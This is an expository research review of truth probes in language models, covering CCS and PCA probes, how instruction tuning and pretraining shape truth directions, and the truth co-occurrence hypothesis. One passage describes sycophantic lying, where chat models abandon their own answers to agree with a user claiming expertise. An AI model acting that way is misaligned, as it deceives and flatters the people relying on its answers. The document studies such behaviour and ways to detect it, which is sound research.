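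Disagreement between layers can be useful in itself. Mallen and colleagues built a detector that records the output of the probe at each layer and learns the usual pattern of outputs from Alice's easy questions. For a new question with outputs $x$, it computes the distance

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the outputs on Alice's easy questions. A large distance means that the pattern across layers is unusual. When they used this distance to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's, the average AUROC was 0.90 with CCS probes and 0.91 with PCA probes. Supervised probes did only slightly better, at 0.92 to 0.95.

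The detector suits label-free probes because nobody has to work out which end of a probe means "true". Reversing the probe at any layer changes $x$, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ together and leaves the distance the same. However, the detector needs a set of questions on which the model is known to behave normally, and it can only flag that the model is handling a question unusually, without identifying the correct answer.

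## How do base and instruction-tuned models differ?

Instruction tuning often makes label-free truth probes more accurate, but it improves the model's own answers much more. A truth direction found in a base model tends to keep working after tuning, at least for simple facts. But the evidence for this comes from supervised probes, which can still work on models where label-free probes fail.

### T5 and two tuned relatives

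The closest early comparison is between T5, UnifiedQA and T0, three of the models that Burns and colleagues tested. UnifiedQA is T5 trained further on question-answering datasets, and T0 is T5 trained further on many tasks written as ordinary prompts. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten datasets.

| Method | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers (calibrated zero-shot) | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 |
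| CCS, trained on one dataset at a time | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| CCS, trained on all datasets together | 72.7 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| PCA probe | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 |
| Two-cluster search | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Supervised ceiling | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 |

"Calibrated" refers to the threshold that balances the two answers. The PCA probe and the two-cluster search both work without labels, using the differences within contrast pairs. The PCA probe looks for the direction along which these differences vary most, while the two-cluster search looks for a direction along which they form two clusters.

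From T5 to UnifiedQA, the model's own accuracy rises by 21.6 points, CCS accuracy by 10.6 and the supervised ceiling by only 5.2. A supervised probe on T5 is more accurate than UnifiedQA's own answers, although the probe has the advantage of learning each task from labels. T5 apparently already had much of the information that UnifiedQA uses to answer, and tuning seems to have mainly taught the model to express it. The recovery gap of CCS also shrinks, from 13.1 to 7.7 points, so truth seems to have become easier to find without labels.

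T0 fits this pattern less well. It has the highest ceiling of the three, but the PCA probe is less accurate on it than on T5. On T0, the two-cluster search does 13.7 points better than the PCA probe, so the contrast pairs do seem to split into true and false groups, but not along the direction of greatest variance. Tuning can evidently make truth more readable while the top principal component comes to reflect something else.

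Training on all the datasets together may help CCS on T0 because the competing features differ between datasets. A feature that stands out in film reviews may hardly vary in questions about physical common sense, so pooling the data makes it less prominent. This would work only if truth lay along a similar direction in many of the datasets, because otherwise pooling would make truth less prominent too.

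T0's earlier exposure to most of the test datasets probably inflates its own accuracy and its ceiling. It doesn't explain why the label-free probes did poorly, since familiar questions should, if anything, have made their task easier. The probes may have done poorly partly because T0's activations come from the decoder, which is closer to the output.

UnifiedQA had been trained on only one of the ten datasets. Even if accuracy on that dataset had gone from 50% to 100%, the average would have risen by just 5 points, so direct overlap can't account for the whole gain in either CCS or the model's answers. T5 isn't a pure base model, because its standard release had already been trained on a mixture of raw text and labelled tasks. The comparison is therefore between a model with less tuning for answering questions and one with more.

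### New knowledge, a moved direction or a new habit

A truth probe may be more accurate after instruction tuning because the model has learned new facts, because its truth direction has moved, perhaps away from a competing feature, or because the model has started to evaluate whether statements are true when it previously only processed the text. The last change would help CCS, which works only if the model evaluates a statement while processing it. Pretraining rewards this evaluation only when it helps predict the text that follows. Tuning rewards correct answers, so a tuned model may evaluate statements more often.

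One way to separate these explanations is to train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the tuned one. Let $A(p, h)$ be the accuracy of a probe trained on model $p$ and tested on the activations of model $h$. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$A(\text{tuned}, \text{tuned}) - A(\text{base}, \text{base}) = \underbrace{A(\text{base}, \text{tuned}) - A(\text{base}, \text{base})}_{\text{same probe, new activations}} + \underbrace{A(\text{tuned}, \text{tuned}) - A(\text{base}, \text{tuned})}_{\text{gain from retraining the probe}}$$

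If instruction tuning moved the truth direction, a probe trained on the base model should fail on the tuned model, and retraining the probe should fix it. If tuning instead gave the model new knowledge or a new habit, the original probe should improve without retraining.

A further test is needed to tell whether the instruction-tuned model's advantage comes from new knowledge or from a new habit of judging statements. New knowledge should help only with facts the base model lacked, whereas a habit should also help with facts it already had. If the cause is habit, prompting the base model to judge the statement too should shrink the advantage.

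### Moving a probe from the base model to the tuned one

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues ran the transfer test with supervised mass-mean probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used six datasets of simple true and false statements, training each probe on five and testing it on the sixth. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the model that supplied the probe named first.

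| Test data | Llama, base on base | Llama, base on tuned | Llama, tuned on tuned | Mistral, base on base | Mistral, base on tuned | Mistral, tuned on tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 95.9 | 94.7 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 83.7 | 88.8 | 84.1 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7 | 92.2 | 88.7 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
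| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 95.1 | 96.2 | 75.2 | 84.2 | 79.9 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| Average | 89.5 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 86.3 | 89.0 | 87.2 |

When tested on the tuned model, a probe trained on the base model scores slightly higher on average than one trained on the tuned model itself, by 0.6 points for Llama and 1.9 for Mistral across the six datasets. On the city statements, Mistral's two probes score almost the same, 95.82% for the base model's and 95.90% for the tuned model's. Since retraining the probe doesn't improve the average score, tuning can't have moved the truth direction much, at least for these statements.

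The same base probe is also more accurate on the tuned models' activations than on the base models', by 3.7 points for Llama and 2.8 for Mistral. About two-thirds of Llama's improvement comes from the city statements, where accuracy rises from 81% to 96%. This could be because tuning makes the model evaluate statements more routinely. New knowledge seems an unlikely reason, since base models can usually identify which countries cities are in.

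The difference in accuracy between base and tuned models could also come from a shift in the probe's scores. Du and colleagues' probe has no constant term, so the boundary between "true" and "false" always sits at a score of zero. If tuning shifts all the city statements along the truth direction, accuracy can change a lot even when the probe ranks the statements exactly as before. Reporting the AUROC, which ignores the threshold, would show whether the ranking changed.

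It is also unclear whether the models were given labelled examples with the statements. The main text describes prompts with four labelled examples before each statement, but the appendix describes training the probes on statements alone. If the examples were included, they would have pushed the base model, too, to judge whether statements are true, and the comparison would understate any difference between the models in that tendency.

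Du and colleagues found that adding the base model's truth direction to the tuned Llama's activations switched its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as adding the tuned model's own direction. The effects were 0.66 to 0.90 for the base direction and 0.62 to 0.88 for the tuned one, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch.

The direction for refusing requests did not survive tuning, even though the tuned model starts from the base model's weights. Adding the tuned Llama's own refusal direction made it refuse all of a set of harmless requests, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. The shared starting weights alone therefore don't explain why the truth direction is stable.

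Du and colleagues also copied activations between models while the models judged statements. Copying from the base model to the tuned one almost always worked, but copying from the tuned model to the base one often failed. They conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

One exception is a version of Mistral 7B with only supervised fine-tuning, which performed at chance in the probe experiments. Du and colleagues left it out of their results. The six test datasets also contain no negated statements, so a probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would pass the test.

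A label-free probe could still work less well after tuning. In the earlier two-feature example, tuning could leave the truth direction unchanged but strengthen the competing feature. Supervised transfer would remain perfect, while the PCA probe's accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%. The results for T0, with a higher ceiling and a worse PCA probe, look a bit like this.

The transfer results suggest that researchers could get around the problem by training a label-free probe on the base model and applying it to the tuned one without retraining. If truth stands out in the base model and tuning preserves its direction, this could work even if truth no longer stands out in the tuned model. Nobody seems to have tried this with CCS or a PCA probe.

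### Polarity-aware CCS

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) used CCS itself to compare newer base and tuned models. However, its probes separate harmful statements from safe ones rather than false statements from true ones. One pair is "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected".

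They added "Yes" and "No" to both statements, trained CCS on the resulting texts, and recorded four probabilities. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the probabilities for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and $h^+$ and $h^-$ those for the harmful one. A consistent probe should treat accepting the safe statement like rejecting the harmful one, so $s^+$ should be close to $h^-$, and $s^-$ close to $h^+$. *Polar consistency* measures how far they are apart:

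$$\mathrm{PC} = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s^+ - h^-)^2 + (s^- - h^+)^2\right]$$

The sign is negative if the "Yes" texts favour one statement and the "No" texts favour the other. Despite the name, the best value is zero. The *contradiction index* is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

$$\mathrm{CI} = s^+ h^+ + s^- h^-$$

| Probe's output | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
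| Accepts the safe statement only | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts both statements | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

An undecided probe gets a perfect polar consistency, so that measure means little without the other one and the accuracy.

Sadiekh and colleagues tested every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models had higher accuracy, a lower contradiction index and less variation between layers than base models. The large models include base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. But the results for tuning combine layers from many models, so it is hard to tell whether all three pairs improved or by how much.

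In models with at least 2 billion parameters, CCS reached 62.5% accuracy in 52.4% of layers and 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 19% and 1.6% of layers in smaller models. All the large models are recent decoders, whereas the small ones include encoders and GPT-2, so architecture and training data may explain part of the difference.

Even in layers with at least 75% accuracy, the probes were not very decisive, with a median contradiction index of 0.41. If a probe gave one statement a probability of $q$ and the other $1 - q$, the index would be $2q(1-q)$, which equals 0.41 when $q$ is about 0.71. On this scale, 0.41 is much closer to the 0.5 of an undecided probe than to the 0 of a fully confident one.

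As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the large models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, so the scores depend on the meaning of the negation and not just on having an extra word.

This is evidence that tuning helps a label-free probe, but only weak evidence about truth. Developers tune models specifically to distinguish harmful from acceptable text, so a probe could improve on these pairs because the model represents harmfulness more strongly, even if it represents truth the same way. Without a supervised probe trained on the same activations for comparison, we also don't know how much accuracy the label-free probe loses by not using labels.

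### Falsehoods that please the user

The simple facts in the transfer tests may be the easiest case for a shared direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also compares base and chat models on *sycophantic lying*, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues first asked a model science and maths questions, then repeated them with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted the model's response as a lie if it switched to that answer.

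Supervised probes were trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic and facts about fictional worlds, then tested on sycophantic answers. Their AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 8B and 70B. In the chat versions, it was 0.59 for 8B and 0.62 for 70B.

Tuning can keep the direction for simple facts while changing how it relates to other falsehoods. Even 0.74 is a weak result, though. The 70B chat model still has a general truth direction, but probes trained only on facts don't find it.

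Ying and colleagues also compared the probes' directions. The ordinary cosine is a poor guide here, because two probes can differ along thousands of directions in which the activations hardly vary. They used a version weighted by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. By this measure, too, the probes for facts and for sycophancy were more alike in the base models than in the chat models.

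In the Qwen 2.5 models, this difference appeared only when the probes had stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights. A probe needs large weights to use a direction along which activations vary little, so the penalty pushes it towards high-variance directions. Label-free probes also search for high-variance directions, so the change in Qwen may affect them more than it affects ordinary supervised probes.

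In every pair of models that Ying and colleagues compared, the same layer worked best before and after tuning. Performance fell more sharply in the late layers of the base models than in those of the tuned models. Perhaps tuned models keep information about truth available into later layers because they are more likely to use it in an answer.

### When the prompt asks for a judgement

If tuning makes a model tend to evaluate statements, the wording of the prompt should matter. Poulis and colleagues found that the supervised truth direction shifts when a prompt asks a question, and that differently worded questions produce directions close to one another. Asking for a judgement, however it is worded, seems to put the model into a fairly consistent state.

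All four models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show whether the effect is stronger after tuning. There is good reason to expect that it is, because a tuned model has been trained on many examples in which a correct answer follows a question. For a base model, the words "Is the following correct?" might come from an exam, a forum or a list of questions without answers, so judging the statement is only one of the things that could help predict the next token.

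The question could also matter more to the base model, because a tuned model might evaluate every statement it reads, whether or not it is asked to. The improvement on Llama's city statements would fit this explanation if the probes did use bare statements.

A proper test would give a base model and its tuned version the same statements, with and without a question about whether each is true. If the tuned model evaluates statements only when asked, adding the question should improve probe accuracy more for the tuned model than for the base model. If it evaluates statements even when not asked, the difference between the two models should be greatest for bare statements and shrink when the question is added. The test should also include a base model with a few worked examples in the prompt, since those can make the task clear without tuning.

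In chat models, it also matters who makes the statement. Ying and colleagues put most of their statements in the assistant's reply to a request for a fact. A false statement there is the assistant's own error or lie, while the same words from the user are a claim to check. A base model has had much less training on this distinction. A probe trained on text without chat formatting could therefore transfer to one role and fail in the other. If an experiment changes both the model and the chat format, we can't tell which change caused the failure.

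### Supervised, preference and reasoning training

Instruction tuning usually has several steps. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model imitates example conversations. In *preference training*, it learns to favour the better of two responses, often with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning on maths, coding and other problems whose answers a program can check. Developers train models to reason mainly through this last step.

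Du and colleagues included a version of Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning only. The base model's probe averaged 91.3% on this version, compared with 89.5% on the base model and 93.2% on Meta's fully tuned model. The supervised version comes from Tülu, an open training recipe, and isn't an earlier stage of Meta's model, so these averages don't establish that the probe improves steadily with each stage of training.

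AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested one model, OLMo-2 32B, at every training stage. They asked it to fact-check political claims and varied the job of the person posting them. Tuning made the model better at fact-checking. When the prompt gave no information about the poster, the difference between the model's answers to false and true claims grew from 0.79 to 1.46 on a probit scale. This is like going from answering "false" to 65% of false claims and 35% of true ones to answering "false" to 77% and 23%.

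They also found two supervised directions, one for truth and one for the status of the poster's job. In the base model's deeper layers, the direction for lower-status jobs pointed slightly away from the direction for false claims, with a cosine of −0.24. This relationship disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. Pushing the base model towards lower status made it slightly more likely to answer "true", but after supervised fine-tuning the same push made the model slightly more likely to answer "false". This reversed effect grew from 0.005 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.009 after DPO and 0.011 in the final model.

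These effects on the model's answers are smaller than one percentage point, and AlDahoul and Zaki found the change in behaviour only with the Tülu 3 recipe. A probe could read the poster's job almost perfectly at every step, so its accuracy would not have shown that the feature's relation to truth had changed.

Supervised fine-tuning also made the biggest difference in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026). The model reads a list of paired words and must recall which word went with another, a task unrelated to truth. On OLMo-2 7B, a supervised probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. In a separate reinforcement-learning run on a related model, output accuracy fell while probe accuracy showed no trend. If the same holds for truth, training after supervised fine-tuning would mostly change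 how models use information that probes can already read.

Outputs keep changing in those steps. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that after each step, models concentrate more probability on their first token, even when they are wrong. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), OLMo 3 7B made more claims supported by the evidence after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone, but it also refused more often. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of its claims that were supported. These results don't come from probes, so the changes may be unrelated to the truth direction.

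The closest experiment for label-free probes is in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), which trained CCS and supervised probes on OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning. It tested how a probe's output for a statement changes when another statement comes before it. Negating the earlier statement should change the output if the model treats that statement as true, but not if the model relies on its own estimate of whether it is true.

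The probes generally responded to the earlier statement, but often to irrelevant ones as well, and the kind of error depended on the model, layer and data. Every statement ended by calling something "correct" or "incorrect", which tends to elicit a judgement even from a base model. The experiment is therefore better suited to studying context than to testing whether tuning creates the tendency to evaluate statements.

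No study seems to have measured a label-free truth probe after each of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in the same model. The largest gap is in reasoning models, which can work out whether a statement is true over many written steps, so the statement's last token may no longer be the right place to probe. Most of the experiment would need few resources because OLMo checkpoints are public, but it would take many CCS runs per checkpoint, because Schouten and Bloem found differences between runs that can be larger than any effect of tuning in the T5 comparison.

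## When in pretraining does a truth direction form, and why?

In the open model Pythia-6.9B, a supervised probe could separate true from false context fairly well after about 14% of pretraining, and it improved slowly after that. Supervised probes on other models also improved early in pretraining. No study seems to have tracked a label-free truth probe through pretraining in models of several sizes.

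Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token whether or not the text is true, so it isn't obvious why a truth direction should form. The most detailed explanation so far is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so keeping track of truth helps a model predict what comes next.

### Falsehoods that keep company

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this idea the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If one claim on a page is false, such as that the moon landing was a hoax, the next is more likely than usual to be false too, perhaps that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can assign a higher probability to the second.

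The idea builds on *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), which proposed that models group authors with shared features into personas, some more truthful than others. The newer account requires only that truth values be correlated within a text, not that truthful authors have a recognisable style.

Ravfogel and colleagues checked for such a correlation in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false. Both events were false in 0.090% of pairs from the same article, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

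This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because an event can be false when the sentence about it is true, as in "The bridge did not collapse." The correlation is also small. With these figures, the label of one event gives about 0.0003 bits about another, compared with 0.15 bits if all the events in an article had the same label. False claims may cluster much more on conspiracy websites, but we can't tell that from news articles.

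### What a model gains by tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the correlation is perfect. Each example is a sequence $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, the sequence is true and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the set of possible attributes $\mathcal{A}$.

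A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first statement was true should give the correct second attribute a probability of

$$P(y' = g(x')) = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

If it also knew whether the sequence was true, it could be certain in true sequences and spread its probability evenly in false ones. As the number of attributes grows, the reduction in average prediction loss approaches

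$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

Suppose there are four attributes and half the sequences are true. A model that ignores truth gives the correct attribute a probability of $0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625$ and each wrong one 0.125, so its average loss is 1.55 bits. If the model's input also included whether each sequence was true, its loss would be 0 bits on true sequences and 2 bits on false ones, or 1 bit on average.

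In practice, the model has to infer this by comparing $y$ with the attribute it has learned for $x$. A random attribute is correct a quarter of the time, so a sequence with a match is true with probability $0.5/0.625 = 0.8$.

| What the model uses to predict the second attribute | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Memorised facts only | 1.55 bits |
| Memorised facts, plus whether the first attribute matches | 1.28 bits |
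| Memorised facts, plus the true/false status of the sequence | 1.00 bits |

With 512 attributes, accidental matches are rare, and checking for a match saves 0.98 bits. The saving also depends on how much of the text is false. Even with unlimited attributes, the saving is at most 0.08 bits when 99% of sequences are true and 0.01 bits when 99.9% are.

### How one layer can compute it

The simplest model in the study has one attention head that averages over all the tokens so far, followed by normalisation, which divides the activation by its length. Each token has its own dimension, so it is possible to see exactly what the model learns. Training changes only a matrix $W$, which determines what each token contributes to the average. It ends up with roughly this structure:

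$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}$$
$$W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

Here $e$ is a token's input vector, $u$ is the output direction that makes the model predict a token, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. The four coefficients are positive, so a subject raises the prediction of its attribute and lowers the prediction of itself, while an attribute does the reverse.

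If all the coefficients are 1, "France" followed by "Paris" gives a total of zero. "France" followed by "Rome" leaves four terms:

$$-e_{\text{France}} + e_{\text{Italy}} + u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$$

In general, the squared length of this total is greater for a false statement by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

Before normalisation, a linear probe can't use the difference in length. The activations for France–Paris and Italy–Rome add up to the same vector as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so no linear probe can score both true statements above both false ones. Normalisation solves this because every activation at the attribute token includes a component of size 1 that marks its position in the sequence. With coefficients of 1, the activation's squared length is 2 for true statements and 3 for false ones, so normalisation shrinks the position component to $1/\sqrt{2}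 = 0.71$ or $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.58$. A threshold of 0.64 on this component separates true statements from false ones.

The same mechanism lowers the prediction loss. At the second subject, normalisation makes the model's prediction sharper after a true statement and flatter after a false one.

The gap of 0.13 along the truth direction is small compared with the parts of the activation specific to France or Rome. A PCA probe could still find this direction, because every contrast pair shares the truth component, while each country or city appears in only a few pairs. By a rough calculation for these coefficients, the truth direction has the most variance once the pairs cover more than about 70 facts. Truth can therefore become more salient because a model has memorised more facts, even if the signal for each fact is no stronger.

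### Memorising first, separating later

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer model with trainable token vectors and attention. The training data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, 99% of the sequences were true, and each batch contained 128 sequences.

The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. It then predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even in false sequences, where that prediction was usually wrong. A supervised probe could not separate true from false sequences until about 7,500 batches, when its performance rose abruptly. By then the model had seen about a million sequences, roughly 10,000 of them false. Around the same time, the model became less confident of the correct attribute in false sequences.

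This order makes sense because the model can't compare an attribute with its memory until it has memorised something. Memorising also helps prediction in 99% of sequences, while tracking truth lowers the loss by at most 0.08 bits on average. When 99.9% of sequences were true, the direction took even longer to form, and with no false sequences it did not form.

However, the simpler model with fixed attention developed a truth direction even without false sequences. Because it averaged over all the tokens, learning to recall facts was enough to create the difference in length. When attention was trainable, the model could ignore the first statement. So co-occurrence favors keeping the comparison, but a truth direction can also start as a by-product of recall.

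The two phases also appeared in small transformers with 2, 5 or 9 layers, trained on CounterFact sentences about one type of fact at a time. Memorisation took about the same time at every depth, but the models differed more in how quickly they became less confident after false statements.

### From the toy model to Pythia

Llama 3 8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts when earlier statements are false. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as likely after two true sentences as after two false ones. Moving the activations along a supervised truth direction raised the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. These results show that the model uses the truth of earlier text, but they don't show that the direction formed because of this use.

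The evidence on timing comes from tests of 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt joined four CounterFact statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. The supervised probe predicted whether those three were true or false. "Facts recalled" is how often the model's top prediction was the correct token, and the entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model's predictions were after false statements than after true ones.

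| Training step | Tokens seen | Facts recalled | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 1% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 6 billion | 24% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 10 billion | 44% | 0.217 | 0.648 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 55% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 42 billion | 66% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 126 billion | 77% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 210 billion | 84% | 0.479 | 0.818 |
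| 143,000 | 300 billion | 88% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

In the toy model, memorisation was almost complete before truth became readable. In Pythia, the two phases mostly overlap, with both improving from about step 3,000. The probe scored 0.383 on the untrained network, where it should score about 0.5, so errors of around 0.1 seem possible. The values at steps 3,000 and 5,000 are therefore too uncertain to date the start precisely. The probe also used several statements, and the truth of a single statement might become readable later.

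Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a real model keeps encountering new facts. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks when models encounter and learn facts, supports this explanation. The model it studied kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining, and learned the largest share of new ones in the last 20,000 steps. Recall also takes time to develop. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), performance plateaus while the attention circuits needed for recall form.

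Once a model can compare statements with the facts it has stored, it should be able to check statements against each new fact as soon as it learns that fact. Much of the probe's later improvement could then come from the model learning more facts rather than from a better truth direction.

Pythia does not seem to use the same mechanism as the toy model, though. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where truth became readable gradually over many layers. The toy model therefore shows one way a truth direction could form, and the Pythia results partly support its order of events but not its circuit.

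### Other checkpoint studies

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, 2024) trained supervised probes on 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model. Probe accuracy on TruthfulQA answers rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. They also took a mass-mean direction from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of the finished chat model. This raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% using the chat model's own direction. By halfway through pretraining, Amber evidently had a direction that was still useful after the rest of pretraining and instruction tuning.

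*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a different result when using each direction on the checkpoint it came from. The researchers applied PCA to the differences between activations for correct and incorrect answers in Crystal, another 7-billion-parameter model. This resembles a PCA probe, but they used labels to decide which activation to subtract from which, and they briefly fine-tuned every checkpoint on chat data. Adding the direction made answers less accurate at early checkpoints and more accurate only at later ones. On two sets of science questions, it helped only at the last checkpoint.

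The two results are compatible if a readable direction forms before the later layers learn to use it. She and her colleagues also found that the first principal component's share of the variance grew during training. We would expect this if truth became more salient, but they didn't test whether this component separated true from false statements in general.

An early rise in probe accuracy can also come from word choice. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used supervised probes for moral content on OLMo-2 1B checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. When a single loaded word was enough to identify the answer, as in "betrayed" versus "greeted", the probe started working at step 1,000 and reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000. When the answer depended on how mild words combined, it started working at about step 5,000. True and false TruthfulQA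 answers may also differ in wording, which could make truth seem readable in Amber earlier than it is.

Model outputs can also change much more from one checkpoint to the next than the smooth Pythia results suggest. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave OLMo 3 models examples of obviously true and false claims, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. Across checkpoints, the models' answers switched repeatedly between matching what was true and what sounded true. On an arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

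These tests did not use probes, so the truth direction may have been stable while the outputs switched between truth and plausibility. Still, a study with only a few widely spaced checkpoints could easily miss such changes or mistake one for a trend.

### Are more data and more parameters interchangeable?

The closest evidence on size comes from features related to truth. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) trained supervised probes to predict whether a model was about to recall a fact correctly. On Pythia models, the AUROC was 0.55 at 70 million parameters, 0.84 at 1.4 billion, 0.86 at 6.9 billion and 0.85 at 12 billion, so it hardly changed above 1.4 billion. Tamoyan and colleagues stress that the probe's accuracy gain over a simple baseline keeps growing with size, but the baseline falls from 82% to 67%, which leaves more room for improvement.

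Ravulapalli and Chadha also found an apparent minimum model size. Their supervised probe for paired words improved during the pretraining of Pythia models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, it showed no reliable improvement and ended at or below chance. All these models were trained on the same text, so for this feature, more training did not make up for too few parameters. It is unknown whether a truth direction also requires a minimum model size.

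Under the co-occurrence account, the training data supplies facts to memorise and false statements that make it useful to check text against those facts. The number of parameters determines how many facts the model can store and whether it can make that comparison. When Ravfogel and colleagues varied the width of their toy model and the number of facts, a supervised probe worked in every case except at the smallest width, 32.

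Below some minimum size, then, extra data should not produce a truth direction. Above it, adding data and adding parameters should have similar effects, because both let the model learn more facts. Supervised probes transfer better to negated statements on Llama 3.1 8B than on Llama 2 7B, which fits this account because the newer model trained on far more text. The models differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

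The account also predicts that the direction should form later if developers filter out most false text, because tracking truth is then less useful. In that case, adding more clean text might help less than adding text with some clusters of falsehoods.

### What co-occurrence leaves out

The toy data contains no negation. A circuit that compares an observed attribute with a remembered one detects only whether the two match, which is the signal that reverses under negation in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Co-occurrence could still lead a model to represent truth as well as the match, since a statement's truth should predict later statements better. But the toy model doesn't show how a network would combine the match with "not". It therefore explains the polarity-dependent direction at least as well as the general one, and it doesn't explain why larger models seem to represent truth more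 abstractly.

False statements in the toy data are also random, whereas those in real text often come from a consistent set of beliefs. If one group of authors always gives the same wrong answers, a model can predict those answers by recognising the group. The useful feature is then which group is writing, and the model could need several directions to represent several groups with different beliefs.

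*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested how models handle consistent errors, using their outputs rather than probes. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on maths problems that came with right and wrong solutions in equal numbers. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the right solution 59% of the probability, measured against all the possible errors. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the right solution got about 50% or slightly less at every size up to 3 billion parameters, although a different rule that corrupted only one step slightly favoured the right solution. When the false rule made up 80% of the solutions, the models preferred it in 90% of comparisons.

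False beliefs that nearly everyone shares are even harder to detect. Ravfogel and colleagues define truth in their data as the attribute that appears most often with a subject. If almost all authors make the same mistake, the model memorises it as the answer, and the mistake appears alongside true statements, so the model should place it on the true side of the direction. A label-free probe that found this direction perfectly would then classify the mistake as true.

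Real facts also constrain one another in ways the toy data does not include. For example, if Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then Paris is in Europe. A popular mistake may conflict with many other things a model has learned, which could help the model reject it even when most of the text repeats it.

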